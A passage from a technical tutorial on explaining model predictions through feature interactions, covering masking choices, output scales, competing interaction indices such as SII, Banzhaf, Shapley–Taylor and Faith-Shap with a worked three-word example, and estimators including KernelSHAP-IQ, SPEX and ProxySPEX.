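pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

At p = 0.5 every mask is equally likely. Larger values make masks that leave more players visible more likely, and smaller values do the opposite. With 60 players, the expected number visible is 18 at p = 0.3, 30 at p = 0.5 and 42 at p = 0.7.

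Treating all masks alike gives most of the weight to those that leave about 30 of the 60 players visible, because there are far more of them than masks that leave 5 or 55 visible. At p = 0.5, the chance that at least 54 players are visible is about 1 in 20 billion. Even at p = 0.7, it is only about 1 in 5,000. An explanation fitted at p = 0.7 therefore mostly describes inputs with about 18 players missing, and a higher value is better for measuring the effect of removing two or three words.

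The choice of p also changes what a pair score means. Suppose two words have an interaction of +4 when a third word is visible and none when it is hidden. Averaged over the random masks, their interaction is 4p, which is 1.2, 2 or 2.8 when p is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A high p keeps inputs closer to the training data but gives less information about what a few players do on their own. However, in tests on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, explanations fitted at 0.7 worked much better on masks drawn at 0.3 than explanations fitted at 0.3 did on masks drawn at 0.7.

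### The output scale

For a classifier, the output to explain is usually a class's logit, log-odds or probability. A class's logit can rise without changing its probability if the other classes' logits rise equally. The log-odds compare the class with all its alternatives. Sumiyasu and colleagues call log-odds the typical choice for image classifiers, but define their own search for important pixels using the probability.

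An interaction can exist on one scale but not on the other. If each of two words adds 2 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is visible, their interaction in log-odds is zero. The table shows the corresponding probabilities for three starting points.

| Log-odds with both hidden | Probability, both hidden | Probability, one visible | Probability, both visible | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
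| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The words seem to reinforce each other in the first row and to be partly redundant in the last only because probability changes slowly with log-odds near 0 and 1. Effects that add in probability can also interact in log-odds. If either word alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and both together raise it to 0.9, the interaction is zero in probability but about +0.5 in log-odds.

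Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs. "Never" lowers the score on its own and raises it next to "fails". Such a rescaling keeps the first effect negative and the second positive, so the interaction stays positive. It also can't remove the interaction between Ada's two sentences, where each has an effect only when the other is visible, or between the duplicate documents, where each has an effect only when the other is hidden. Interactions that only make an effect larger or smaller depend on the scale.

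### Scoring generated text

A generated answer has many tokens, so there is no single class to score. For generation tasks, Butler and colleagues take the model's answer to the complete input and compute the perplexity of that same answer on each masked input. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the model gives the answer a higher probability.

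Perplexity is also a nonlinear function of the average log-probability. Suppose the average log-probability is −3 with two documents hidden, −2 with either visible and −1 with both. The effects add, but the perplexities are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which gives an interaction of about +8. The positive sign means that the second document lowers the perplexity by less than the first did, not that the two documents are synergistic.

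Scoring only the original answer also leaves out what the model would have written instead. If masking changes "The office closed in May" to "It closed in May", the original wording becomes less likely even though the content is the same. A low score doesn't distinguish this rewording from a wrong date or a refusal.

FeatureSHAP has the model generate a new answer for each masked prompt and scores its similarity to the original answer from 0 to 1. It compares code by wording, syntax and data flow, and summaries by meaning. Vitale and colleagues rejected a pass-or-fail test for code because the original and new programs might both fail, which would hide any change. Their method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, but it doesn't show the direction in which an answer changed.

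Measuring a particular property of the answers is more direct. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* generates 100 answers to one prompt and examines the spread of their sentiment scores. Removing the word "horrible" moves the average above zero, though individual answers still vary. An average like this can serve as v(S), but it requires 100 generations per mask and is still noisy. If single answers have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 100 has a standard error of 0.1, and an interaction calculated from four such averages has a standard error of 0.2. Pair scores much smaller than 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

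### Checking the choices

Testing whether the strongest pairs depend on these choices takes few extra model calls. A second mask needs three new calls per pair in the four-call test, because the full input contains no mask. Switching between log-odds and probability needs no new calls, because both come from the same run. For each pair, the explanation should give the sign and size under both masks and both scales, along with the unit and, for random masks, the value of p.

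If an interaction changes only with the scale, the raw outputs for the four inputs will show whether the curvature of the probability scale caused the change. If it changes with the mask, it helps to test a few pairs that should not matter, such as blank patches or neutral words. If these pairs have about the same interaction as the pair of interest, the mask is the likely cause. If their interactions are near zero, the results under the two masks may measure different things, as with "the" and "film" above, and the report should give both results separately instead of averaging them.

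## Choosing an interaction index

The units, the mask and the output determine the value function, but a pair's interaction still depends on which other words are visible. An *interaction index* is a rule that combines these results into one score per group. Several indices are in use, and they can give the same pair scores with opposite signs.

The three-word game below is enough to show this. It keeps the earlier numbers for "never" and "fails" and adds "impress", again with invented outputs.

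| none | never | fails | impress | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | +4 |

### Discrete derivatives and Möbius coefficients

The difference of four outputs from the earlier sections has a name, the *discrete derivative*. For players i and j, with a set T of other players visible, it is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

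For "fails" and "impress" with "never" hidden, this gives −1 + 2 − 2 + 0 = −1. With "never" visible, it gives 4 − 2 + 1 − 1 = +2. So the two words together score less than the sum of their effects when "never" is hidden, and more when it is visible. For a group S of any size, the definition is

Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L)

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S.

The discrete derivative for "never fails" is 5 when "impress" is hidden and 8 when it is visible. But revealing the two words together raises the output by 2 in both cases, from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4.

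The *Möbius coefficient* m(S), also called the Harsanyi dividend in game theory, is the discrete derivative with everything else hidden, Δ_S(∅). The coefficients here are −1, −2 and +2 for the single words, 5 for "never fails", −2 for "never impress" and −1 for "fails impress". These six numbers add up to 1, but the output with all three words visible is 4, so the triple's coefficient is 3.

*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) highlights that the output for any set of visible players is exactly the sum of these coefficients over all groups inside that set. For example, the output for "Never impress" is −1 + 2 − 2 = −1. No other set of scores adds up to the output in this way for every set of visible players.

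This exactness has drawbacks. There are 2ⁿ coefficients, and those of small groups depend entirely on heavily masked inputs. Noise also grows with group size. If each output has an independent error of 0.1, the coefficient of a group of five combines 32 outputs and has an error of almost 0.6.

### Averaging over the other players

The *Shapley interaction index*, or SII, averages the discrete derivative over contexts. Roubens and Grabisch defined it in their 1999 paper as

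I(S) = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! × Δ_S(T)

where the sum runs over all sets T of players outside S. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe an equivalent procedure. Glue the group into one block, reveal the block and the other players in random order, and take the discrete derivative just before the block appears. For "fails" and "impress", "never" comes before the block half of the time, so the score is the average of −1 and +2, which is +0.5. The same calculation gives 6.5 for "never fails" and −0.5 for "never impress".

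For a single player, the SII is the Shapley value, which is 1.5 for "never", 1 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress". These three values already add up to the full output of 4. Adding the pair scores brings the total to 10.5, so a chart that shows both Shapley values and SII pair scores counts the same effects more than once.

The *Banzhaf interaction index*, from the same 1999 paper, gives every context equal weight:

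B(S) = Σ Δ_S(T) / 2^(n − |S|)

This amounts to flipping a fair coin for each other player. With three players, the pair scores match the SII because each pair leaves only one other player to reveal. The single scores are 1.25, 0.75 and 1.25, which sum to 3.25, less than the output.

In exchange, Banzhaf scores stay consistent when units merge. If we treat "never fails" as one player, the outputs are 2 for "never fails", 2 for "impress" and 4 for both, so the merged player has a score of 2 and doesn't interact with "impress". Adding the Banzhaf scores of the separate words gives the same results, 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 for the score and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for the interaction with "impress". The Shapley values of "never" and "fails" add up to 2.5 instead. Game theorists call this property *2-efficiency*, and it is useful when two models' tokenizers split the same word differently.

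### Scores that add up to the output

Most readers want scores for words and pairs that together account for the output. Three indices provide these by setting a maximum order k and dividing v(everything) − v(nothing) among all groups of up to k players. At k = 2, the triple gets no score of its own, and each index distributes its coefficient of 3 differently.

**k-SII.** *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) introduced this index under the name n-Shapley values. The index keeps the SII for groups of the maximum order and adjusts the smaller groups' scores so that all the scores add up to the correct total. At order 2, a player's own score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores. For "never", this is 1.5 − (6.5 − 0.5)/2 = −1.5. "Fails" gets −2.5 and "impress" gets 1.5.

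**Shapley–Taylor.** Dhamdhere and colleagues keep the Möbius coefficients for all groups below the maximum order, so the single scores are −1, −2 and +2. For a pair, they reveal the players in random order, take the pair's discrete derivative just before its first member appears, and average over the orders. "Never" comes before both "fails" and "impress" in a third of the orders, so the pair "fails" and "impress" gets 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0. The other two pairs get 6 and −1. Each pair's score includes a third of the triple's coefficient of 3.

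**Faith-Shap** (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses the scores whose sums best match v over all masked inputs, using the same weights that make a linear fit return Shapley values. An input with s of n players visible gets a weight proportional to 1 / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s players from n. The fit must be exact for the empty and the complete input.

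Faith-Shap and k-SII give the same scores in the three-word game, but their scores differ in games with four or more players. If the only effect is +1 when all four players are visible, k-SII gives each pair 1/3 and each single player −1/4, Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5, and Shapley–Taylor gives 1/6 and 0. All three sets of scores add up to 1. Muschalik and colleagues report that k-SII at order 2, like Faith-Shap, solves a best-fit problem, but with slightly different weights, which explains why the scores from these two indices are so close.

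Tsai and colleagues also define *Faith-Banzhaf*, the best fit when every masked input counts equally. Hammer and Holzman had already solved this fitting problem in 1992. The pair scores here are again 6.5, −0.5 and 0.5, with single scores of −1.75, −2.75 and 1.25 and a constant of 0.375. All seven numbers add up to 3.625 rather than 4.

The next table shows the size of the error from predicting the outputs with each set of scores. The last row gives R² over all eight inputs.

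| Words visible | Möbius coefficients, no triple | Shapley–Taylor | k-SII and Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| R² | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Without its three-word interaction term, the Möbius explanation is exact for smaller sets of words but least accurate on the full sentence. Shapley–Taylor is exact on the full sentence and on each word alone, so it errs only on pairs of words. Faith-Banzhaf has the lowest total error but matches none of the outputs exactly.

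The disagreement comes only from effects that involve more players than the explanation allows. Bordt proved that all three efficient indices recover a model's own terms if the model has no interactions above the maximum order. If the triple's coefficient were 0, they would all return the Möbius coefficients. The same happens when the explanation goes up to order n, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes for n-Shapley values. A large gap between two efficient indices therefore suggests that the maximum order is too low.

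### Fourier coefficients

Butler and colleagues express the value function through parities instead. The *Fourier coefficient* of a group T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S)

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S of visible players. An output counts positively if an even number of the group's members is visible, and negatively if the number is odd. For "never fails" the eight signed outputs add up to 13, so the coefficient is 13/8 = 1.625.

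Fourier coefficients are useful for shortening an explanation. Because the parity functions are orthogonal, leaving out a group T raises the average squared error by exactly F(T)², whatever else the explanation contains. In the three-word game, the single words account for about 25 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and adding the pair "never fails" raises this to 95 per cent. The triple contributes less than 4 per cent, although its Möbius coefficient is the second largest.

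They are harder to read as effects. "Never" has a coefficient of −0.625, yet its Banzhaf score is +1.25. The conversion is

B(T) = (−2)^|T| F(T)

so the sign flips for groups of odd size, and the factor doubles with each extra player. For "never fails" it gives 4 × 1.625 = 6.5. The conversion table in Butler and colleagues' appendix prints −2F(T) for groups of every size, which is correct only for single players. Their formula for Faith-Banzhaf has the right factor.

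The Möbius coefficient m(T) can be computed from the same list as (−2)^|T| times the sum of F over all groups that contain T. For "never fails" this is 4 × (1.625 − 0.375) = 5.

### One pair, several signs

The table below collects all the scores. The four indices marked with an asterisk have a maximum order of 2.

| Index | never | fails | impress | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress | all three |
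|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | −1 | −2 | 2 | 5 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| SII | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| k-SII* | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Shapley–Taylor* | −1 | −2 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 | – |
| Faith-Shap* | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Faith-Banzhaf* | −1.75 | −2.75 | 1.25 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | – |
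| Fourier | −0.625 | −0.375 | −0.625 | 1.625 | −0.125 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

The interaction between "never" and "fails" is strongly positive under every index, but the score for "fails" and "impress" is −1, 0 or +0.5, depending on the index. The maximum order also matters, since k-SII gives this pair +0.5 at order 2 and −1 at order 3. A claim that two words interact, or that they reinforce each other, is therefore incomplete without the index and its maximum order.

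The indices are based on different assumptions about how much of the rest of the input is visible. Suppose each other player is visible with probability x. The average interaction of "fails" and "impress" is then −1 × (1 − x) + 2x, or 3x − 1. Tsai and colleagues collect results showing that each index corresponds to either a fixed value of x or an average over a range of values.

| Score for a pair | Visibility x of each other player | Weight on nearly empty inputs | Share of a t-way effect | fails, impress |
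|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0 | 100% | 0 for t > 2 | −1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | Varies, mostly low | 19% | 2 / (t(t − 1)) | 0 |
| SII and k-SII, order 2 | Varies evenly from 0 to 1 | 10% | 1 / (t − 1) | 0.5 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | Varies, mostly near 1/2 | 3% | 6 / (t(t + 1)) | 0.5 |
| Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | 1/2 | Almost 0% | 1 / 2^(t − 2) | 0.5 |
| Four-call test on the full input | 1 | 0% | 1 | 2 |

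The third column shows, for an input with 60 players, the weight each index puts on contexts in which at most 5 of the other 58 players are visible. Shapley–Taylor puts almost a fifth of its weight on these contexts, so it is affected more than Faith-Shap or Banzhaf when heavily masked inputs produce unreliable outputs. The p-weighted masks that Baniecki and colleagues use correspond to x = p. They would give the pair "fails" and "impress" an interaction of −0.1 at p = 0.3 and +1.1 at p = 0.7.

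The fourth column gives the share of a t-player group's Möbius coefficient that goes to each pair in the group. A pair's score is the sum of these contributions over all groups that contain it. If ten words have an effect of 1 only when all ten are visible, each pair gets 0.11 from the SII, 0.05 from Faith-Shap, 0.02 from Shapley–Taylor and 0.004 from Banzhaf.

Thies and colleagues list the general shares for groups of other sizes. A group of s players inside a group of t gets 1/(t − s + 1) of the larger group's coefficient under the SII and 1/2^(t − s) under Banzhaf. Under Shapley–Taylor, a group of the maximum order k gets 1/C(t, k), and groups smaller than k get nothing from larger ones. Faith-Shap at order 2 also lowers each member's single score by 2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) times the coefficient, which keeps the total correct.

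### The dispute over axioms

When only individual players get scores, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four axioms. *Linearity* requires that if two value functions are added, their scores add too. *Symmetry* gives interchangeable players equal scores. *Dummy* gives a player that never changes the output a score of zero, and *efficiency* makes the scores add up to v(everything) − v(nothing). When groups get scores as well, many indices satisfy these axioms, and researchers add different requirements to single out one index.

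Roubens and Grabisch dropped the efficiency axiom for groups and added a *recursive* axiom. It requires the interaction of two players to equal one player's value when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is always absent. In the three-word game, "fails" has a Shapley value of 4 if "never" is always visible and −2.5 if "never" is always hidden. The pair's SII is the difference, 6.5. Tsai and colleagues object that this axiom mainly serves to make the index unique, but it also gives the score a clear meaning.

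Dhamdhere and colleagues consider efficiency essential. They take a model in which three features each add 1 and all three together add a further c, and they expect each pair to score c/3. The SII gives each pair c/2, or 1.5c in total. k-SII corrects for this by lowering each single-feature score from 1 to 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but the scores then don't add up to the output.) If c is greater than 6, features that always help get negative individual scores. To prevent this, they add an *interaction distribution* axiom, which keeps a larger group's effect out of the scores of groups below the maximum order. Shapley–Taylor is the only index that satisfies this axiom together with the other four.

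Dhamdhere and colleagues' other example is a majority vote, where the output is 1 if at least two of three features are present. The SII of every pair is zero, which they find unintuitive because the outcome depends only on combinations of features. The zero is the average of two opposite effects, since two features reinforce each other when the third is absent (+1) and are redundant when it is present (−1). Shapley–Taylor gives +1/3 because it weights the first case twice as heavily. Neither pairwise score shows this change of sign, but the triple's score of −2 does, although they call that score unintuitive as well.

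Tsai and colleagues accept efficiency but reject the interaction distribution axiom. They argue that Shapley–Taylor's single scores describe each player only when it is alone, so the pair scores have to account for everything else. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also notes that Shapley–Taylor treats lower orders differently from the highest one. Tsai and colleagues' main example is a task for 11 people. One person working alone achieves nothing. Larger teams produce 1 unit per member, minus 0.1 for every pair of members to allow for conflict. The pair scores should therefore be about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and Banzhaf −0.113, but the SII gives 0 and Shapley–Taylor +0.1.

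Nearly empty contexts are again the cause. With nobody else present, two people have an interaction of +1.9, because a team needs at least two people to produce anything. With one other person present, the interaction is −1.1, and with two or more others it is −0.1. The SII gives equal weight to each of the ten possible numbers of other people, and the values happen to cancel exactly. A masked language model could behave similarly if it needed a few visible words to produce a meaningful output.

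Tsai and colleagues add the requirement that the scores be the best fit to the value function under some weighting of the inputs. Faith-Shap is the only index that meets both this requirement and the four axioms. If 2-efficiency replaces efficiency, the only one is Faith-Banzhaf. The requirement suits explanations that people will use to predict the model's behaviour. Indices that don't meet it aren't wrong, because finding the best fit is a different task from measuring what a word does alone.

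The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf is also contested. Muschalik and colleagues prefer efficient Shapley-based indices for machine learning, partly because they range from the Shapley value at order 1 to the Möbius coefficients at order n. Faith-Banzhaf also ends at the Möbius coefficients, so the difference is whether the scores must add up exactly. They should in a chart that divides one prediction among its inputs. When the goal is to predict outputs on random masks, requiring exactness on the full input reduces accuracy on other masks, as the error table showed.

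On real text, the dispute may matter less for the strongest pairs. Tsai and colleagues explained a BERT model's predictions on short film reviews and found that Faith-Shap, Shapley–Taylor and the SII picked out similar interactions. For example, Faith-Shap gave "never forgot" a score of +0.818, although each word's own score was negative. The single-word scores differed more. Those from Shapley–Taylor showed only how the model scored a text of one word, and those from the SII were Shapley values, which can't be compared directly with the pair scores. The comparison was informal and used examples from one small model, so it doesn't rule out weaker pairs changing sign between indices.

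### Matching the index to the question

If a surrogate already provides Möbius or Fourier coefficients, switching to another index requires only arithmetic and no new model calls, so a second index for the most important pairs takes little compute. If a pair's sign differs between the two indices, its discrete derivatives with different words visible will show where the sign changes. The next section covers how to estimate the coefficients from a limited number of model calls.

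| Question | Index | Do the scores add up to the output? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this group add when nothing else is visible? | Möbius | Yes, but only with all orders included | Relies on heavily masked inputs |
| How much does one word change another's Shapley value? | SII | No, the single scores alone already do | Can't be stacked with Shapley values in one chart |
| How does this prediction divide into words and pairs? | k-SII or Faith-Shap | Yes | Single scores absorb part of the higher-order effects |
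| What does each word do alone, and what do pairs add? | Shapley–Taylor | Yes | Pairs absorb all higher-order effects |
| How do two words interact when about half the input is visible? | Banzhaf | No | Says little about nearly complete inputs |
| Which words and pairs best predict outputs on random masks? | Faith-Banzhaf | Only approximately | Not exact on the full input |
| Which few groups explain most of the variation? | Fourier | Yes, after flipping the sign of odd-sized groups | Signs and sizes are hard to read as effects |
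| What happens if I remove these two words from the full text? | Four-call test | No | Covers only one context |

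## Estimating interactions with a limited number of model calls

The three-word game has only eight outputs, so we could calculate every index exactly. A 100-word review has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible masks. Even if we score only small groups, 100 words form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. A method has to find and measure the groups that matter with a few thousand model calls. It can score every pair in a short input, but for long inputs it needs an assumption about which groups are likely to matter, and that assumption may be wrong for a particular model.

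### Short inputs: running every mask

At 10 milliseconds per call, running every mask takes less than 3 minutes for 14 players, about 3 hours for 20 and almost 4 days for 25. The package by Muschalik and colleagues can then compute 20 indices and related quantities from the same outputs. These scores have no sampling error, so they are the standard for judging estimates. Using sentences instead of words as players can make exact computation feasible for longer texts.

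### Sampling

The Shapley interaction index (SII) can be estimated from its definition by revealing the players in a random order and taking the discrete derivative of each adjacent pair. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) point out in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that each evaluation then updates only a small fraction of the scores. With 100 players, one order takes about 200 calls and covers 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so measuring each pair once on average takes about 10,000 calls.

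SHAP-IQ, a method from 2023, uses every model output to estimate every score. The calculation is simplest for Banzhaf pair scores and uniformly random masks. Each output gets a plus sign if both members of the pair are visible or both are hidden, and a minus sign if only one is visible. The estimate is four times the average of the signed outputs. All 4,950 pairs use the same outputs, but the signs differ from pair to pair.

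The drawback is that the estimates are noisy. Suppose one word adds 10 to the output whatever else is visible, and the other 99 words do nothing. Every interaction is zero, but with 10,000 masks each estimated pair score has a standard error of about 0.28, and the largest false score among the 4,950 pairs would typically be around 1. For triples, the multiplier is eight instead of four, which doubles the error. Thies and colleagues proved a related result for the SII when every number of visible players is equally likely. For a fixed number of masks, their variance bound grows in proportion to n for pairs and n² for triples.

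A later method, SVARM-IQ, reduces the noise by sorting masks into classes by size and by which members of the group are visible, then averaging within each class. It was the most accurate estimator of the SII in tests before KernelSHAP-IQ.

Sampling noise produces many middling scores that change when we repeat the estimate with new masks. A real interaction should keep its sign and approximate size.

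### Weighted regression

KernelSHAP-IQ estimates scores by fitting them to the outputs, one order at a time. It begins with KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's weighted linear fit, which returns Shapley values. It then subtracts the fitted values from the outputs and fits pair scores to what remains.

The two-word version of "never fails" shows why this works. The prediction from the Shapley values was 2.5 too high when only one word was visible and exact otherwise. In the pair step, a pair with score φ changes the prediction by −φ/2 when exactly one of its members is visible and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Correcting the error requires −φ/2 = −2.5, so φ = 5, which is the interaction we calculated before.

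With more players, the pair step is a weighted regression over many masks. A mask with t visible players gets a weight of 1/C(n − 4, t − 2), except that masks with at most one player visible or at most one hidden get a very large weight. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the regression returns the exact SII for pairs when all masks are included. They conjecture that the same is true for triples and larger groups, and this held in their numerical checks.

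KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ were the most accurate for pairs of tokens in tests on 14-token film-review excerpts, where exact scores were available. KernelSHAP-IQ was the most accurate for triples. A simpler variant of KernelSHAP-IQ fits interactions of all orders in a single regression. It does well with few model calls, but its interaction scores don't converge to the correct values as the number of calls grows.

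Regression needs more masks than there are unknown scores. This is easy with 14 players, which form 91 pairs, but 100 players form 4,950. With too few masks, many different sets of scores fit the outputs equally well, so the fit is excellent on the masks used for it but poor on new ones. Errors also carry over between orders, because the pair step fits its scores to any errors left by the single scores.

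A penalty on the scores can help when most of them are zero. Kang and colleagues recommend a LASSO fit of Fourier coefficients when the input isn't too long and the relevant groups are small. They found that it usually predicts outputs better than the regressions for Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. But it still has to list every candidate group, which already means about 20,900 terms for 50 words and groups of up to three.

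### SPEX: adding coefficients together

SPEX avoids the list. It assumes that the value function is *sparse*, meaning that only a few of its 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients are large, and that the large ones belong to small groups. Kang and colleagues choose the masks so that a decoder can separate the coefficients in the outputs.

SPEX builds its masks from b imaginary switches and links each word at random to some of them. A word is visible when an odd number of its switches are on. With b = 8, the switches have 256 settings, which give 256 masks. Applying the Fourier formula to the switches instead of the words produces 256 totals. Each total is the sum of the true coefficients of all the groups in one *bucket*.

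We can try this with two switches and the three-word game from the previous section. Link "never" to switch A, "fails" to switch B and "impress" to both. The settings give these four masks:

| Switches on | Visible words | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 |
| A | never, impress | −1 |
| B | fails, impress | −1 |
| A and B | never, fails | +2 |

A group's bucket depends on which switches are linked to an odd number of its members. For "impress" these are A and B, and for the pair "never fails" they are also A and B. The two groups therefore share a bucket, and its total is

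(0 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1

This is the sum of their Fourier coefficients, 1.625 for the pair and −0.625 for "impress". With 100 words and eight switches, each bucket holds 2⁹² groups. If the function is sparse, many buckets contain just one large coefficient. The bucket's total is a good estimate of that coefficient, but it doesn't show which group the coefficient belongs to.

### SPEX: identifying the group

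SPEX finds the group by repeating the masks with some words flipped between visible and hidden. Flipping one word changes the sign of every coefficient whose group contains that word and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows how these flips affect the bucket total of 1.

| Word flipped in all four masks | Bucket total | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| never | −2.25 | changes |
| fails | −2.25 | changes |
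| impress | +2.25 | stays the same |

The sign changes for "never" and "fails" but not for "impress", so the dominant group is the pair "never fails". The totals aren't exactly ±1.625 because "impress" also contributes to them, but its coefficient is too small to change their signs.

Flipping 100 words one at a time would take 100 repetitions. SPEX instead flips a set of words at once, which changes the sign if the group contains an odd number of them. There are about 79 million groups of up to five words, so telling them apart requires at least 27 yes-or-no answers. SPEX takes its sets from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communications. For groups of up to t words out of n, it needs about t·log₂(n) sets, which is 33 for t = 5 and n = 100.

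The extra answers let the decoder correct some wrong signs, which can occur when small coefficients in the same bucket add noise. Kang and colleagues show that decoding succeeds if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, SPEX can identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but a group of five allows no wrong signs. Their decoder improves on this limit by also trying alternatives for the least certain signs.

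Some buckets hold several large coefficients and can't be decoded at first. SPEX therefore uses three independent sets of random links (C = 3), so that groups that collide in one set usually fall into different buckets in another. After identifying a group, it estimates the coefficient from the bucket totals and subtracts it from the group's bucket in all three sets. In the example, subtracting the coefficient for "never fails" leaves totals whose signs identify "impress". SPEX repeats this process, called *message passing*, until it finds no more groups.

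If 200 coefficients matter and each of the three sets has 256 buckets, a given coefficient is alone in its bucket in any one set about 46 per cent of the time, and in at least one set about 84 per cent of the time. Subtracting the coefficients already found can then isolate many of the rest.

### What SPEX costs and how it fails

The number of model calls is about

C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂(n) = 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64 ≈ 25,500

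for 100 words with the settings from the paper. The exact number is somewhat different, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths. For 100 words the code has 40 sets, and with the unflipped masks the upper limit is 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 calls. Butler and colleagues put the cost at about 20,000. All the masks are known in advance, so the calls can run in parallel.

For 1,000 words, the formula gives only about 38,000 calls because it depends on the logarithm of the length. This assumes that 256 buckets are still enough, but a longer text may well have more coefficients that matter.

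SPEX fails when too many coefficients are large. Most buckets then contain several of them, the signs don't match any small group, and the decoder returns few groups or wrong ones. The resulting formula is bad at predicting the model's output on new masks. A smaller budget has the same effect because it allows fewer buckets. With about 5,300 calls for 100 words, SPEX can use only 32 buckets per set. If 200 coefficients matter, each has a 0.2 per cent chance of being alone in its bucket. This helps explain why Butler and colleagues found that SPEX could compete with a plain LASSO fit of single words only at their larger budgets.

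Kang and colleagues report that only a tiny share of the coefficients in their fitted formulas are non-zero. This is limited evidence for sparsity, because any list of a few hundred groups is a tiny share of the 2ⁿ possible groups. Testing how well a short list predicts the model's output on new masks is more informative, and a later section covers those tests. There is also no proof that SPEX works under stated conditions, and its developers leave the theory to future work. SPEX adapts an older algorithm that failed on every problem in the paper.

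The structured masks also have practical drawbacks. SPEX needs all 256 outputs to compute a bucket total, so it can't simply drop a few failed calls. Each word is visible in about half of the masks, so SPEX can't use p-weighted masks to keep more of the text visible. Its scores are best suited to Fourier and Banzhaf questions, and they depend on how the model behaves with half of its input missing.

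### ProxySPEX: learning the outputs with trees

Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX to reduce the number of model calls. It runs the model on uniformly random masks and trains a second model, the *proxy*, which needs much less compute, to predict the outputs. It then extracts the interactions from the proxy without calling the original model again.

The proxy consists of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree splits the masks by whether one player is visible, splits each part again by another player, and ends in leaves that each hold a predicted output. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors remaining after the earlier ones.

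We can calculate a tree's Fourier coefficients exactly by working up from the leaves. For example, a tree for the two-word game might split on "never" and then on "fails". When "never" is hidden, the leaves are 0 and −2. Half their sum is the constant, −1, and half their difference is the coefficient of "fails", +1. When "never" is visible, the leaves are −1 and +2, so the constant is 0.5 and the coefficient of "fails" is −1.5.

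At the top split, the overall coefficient of "fails" is half the sum of its two coefficients, (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25. The pair's coefficient is half their difference, (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by four gives its interaction, 5. For an ensemble, each coefficient is the sum of the corresponding coefficients in its trees.

A tree of depth d can have up to 4ᵈ coefficients, so ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. For film reviews and captioned pictures, about 200 coefficients predicted the outputs as well as the longer list did. An optional last step refits the remaining coefficients to the model's outputs. The current code in shapiq chooses the cut-off automatically, keeping the coefficients that account for 95 per cent of the sum of squared coefficients, excluding the constant. It then refits them with a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and converts them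 to the user's chosen index.

### The hierarchy assumption

Trees find interactions efficiently only if the groups are *hierarchical*, meaning that when a large group matters, some of its smaller subgroups matter too. A tree grows greedily, choosing the split that reduces the error most at each step. If "never" has an effect of its own, the tree is likely to split on it early, and later splits can then capture how the effect of "fails" differs between the two sides. But if three words matter only through the parity of how many are visible, splitting on any one of them doesn't reduce the error, so the greedy rule gives no guidance toward the triple.

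Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with the *direct subset rate*. They take the k largest Fourier coefficients, remove one member at a time from each group, and check what share of the smaller groups is also on the list. They then average over the groups. In their example, the four largest coefficients belong to the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The empty group counts as 1 by convention. Removing the only member of {1} or {2} leaves the empty group, which is on the list, so both score 1. Removing 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is on the list, but removing 1 leaves {3}, which isn't. The pair scores 1/2, and the average is

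(1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2) / 4 = 7/8

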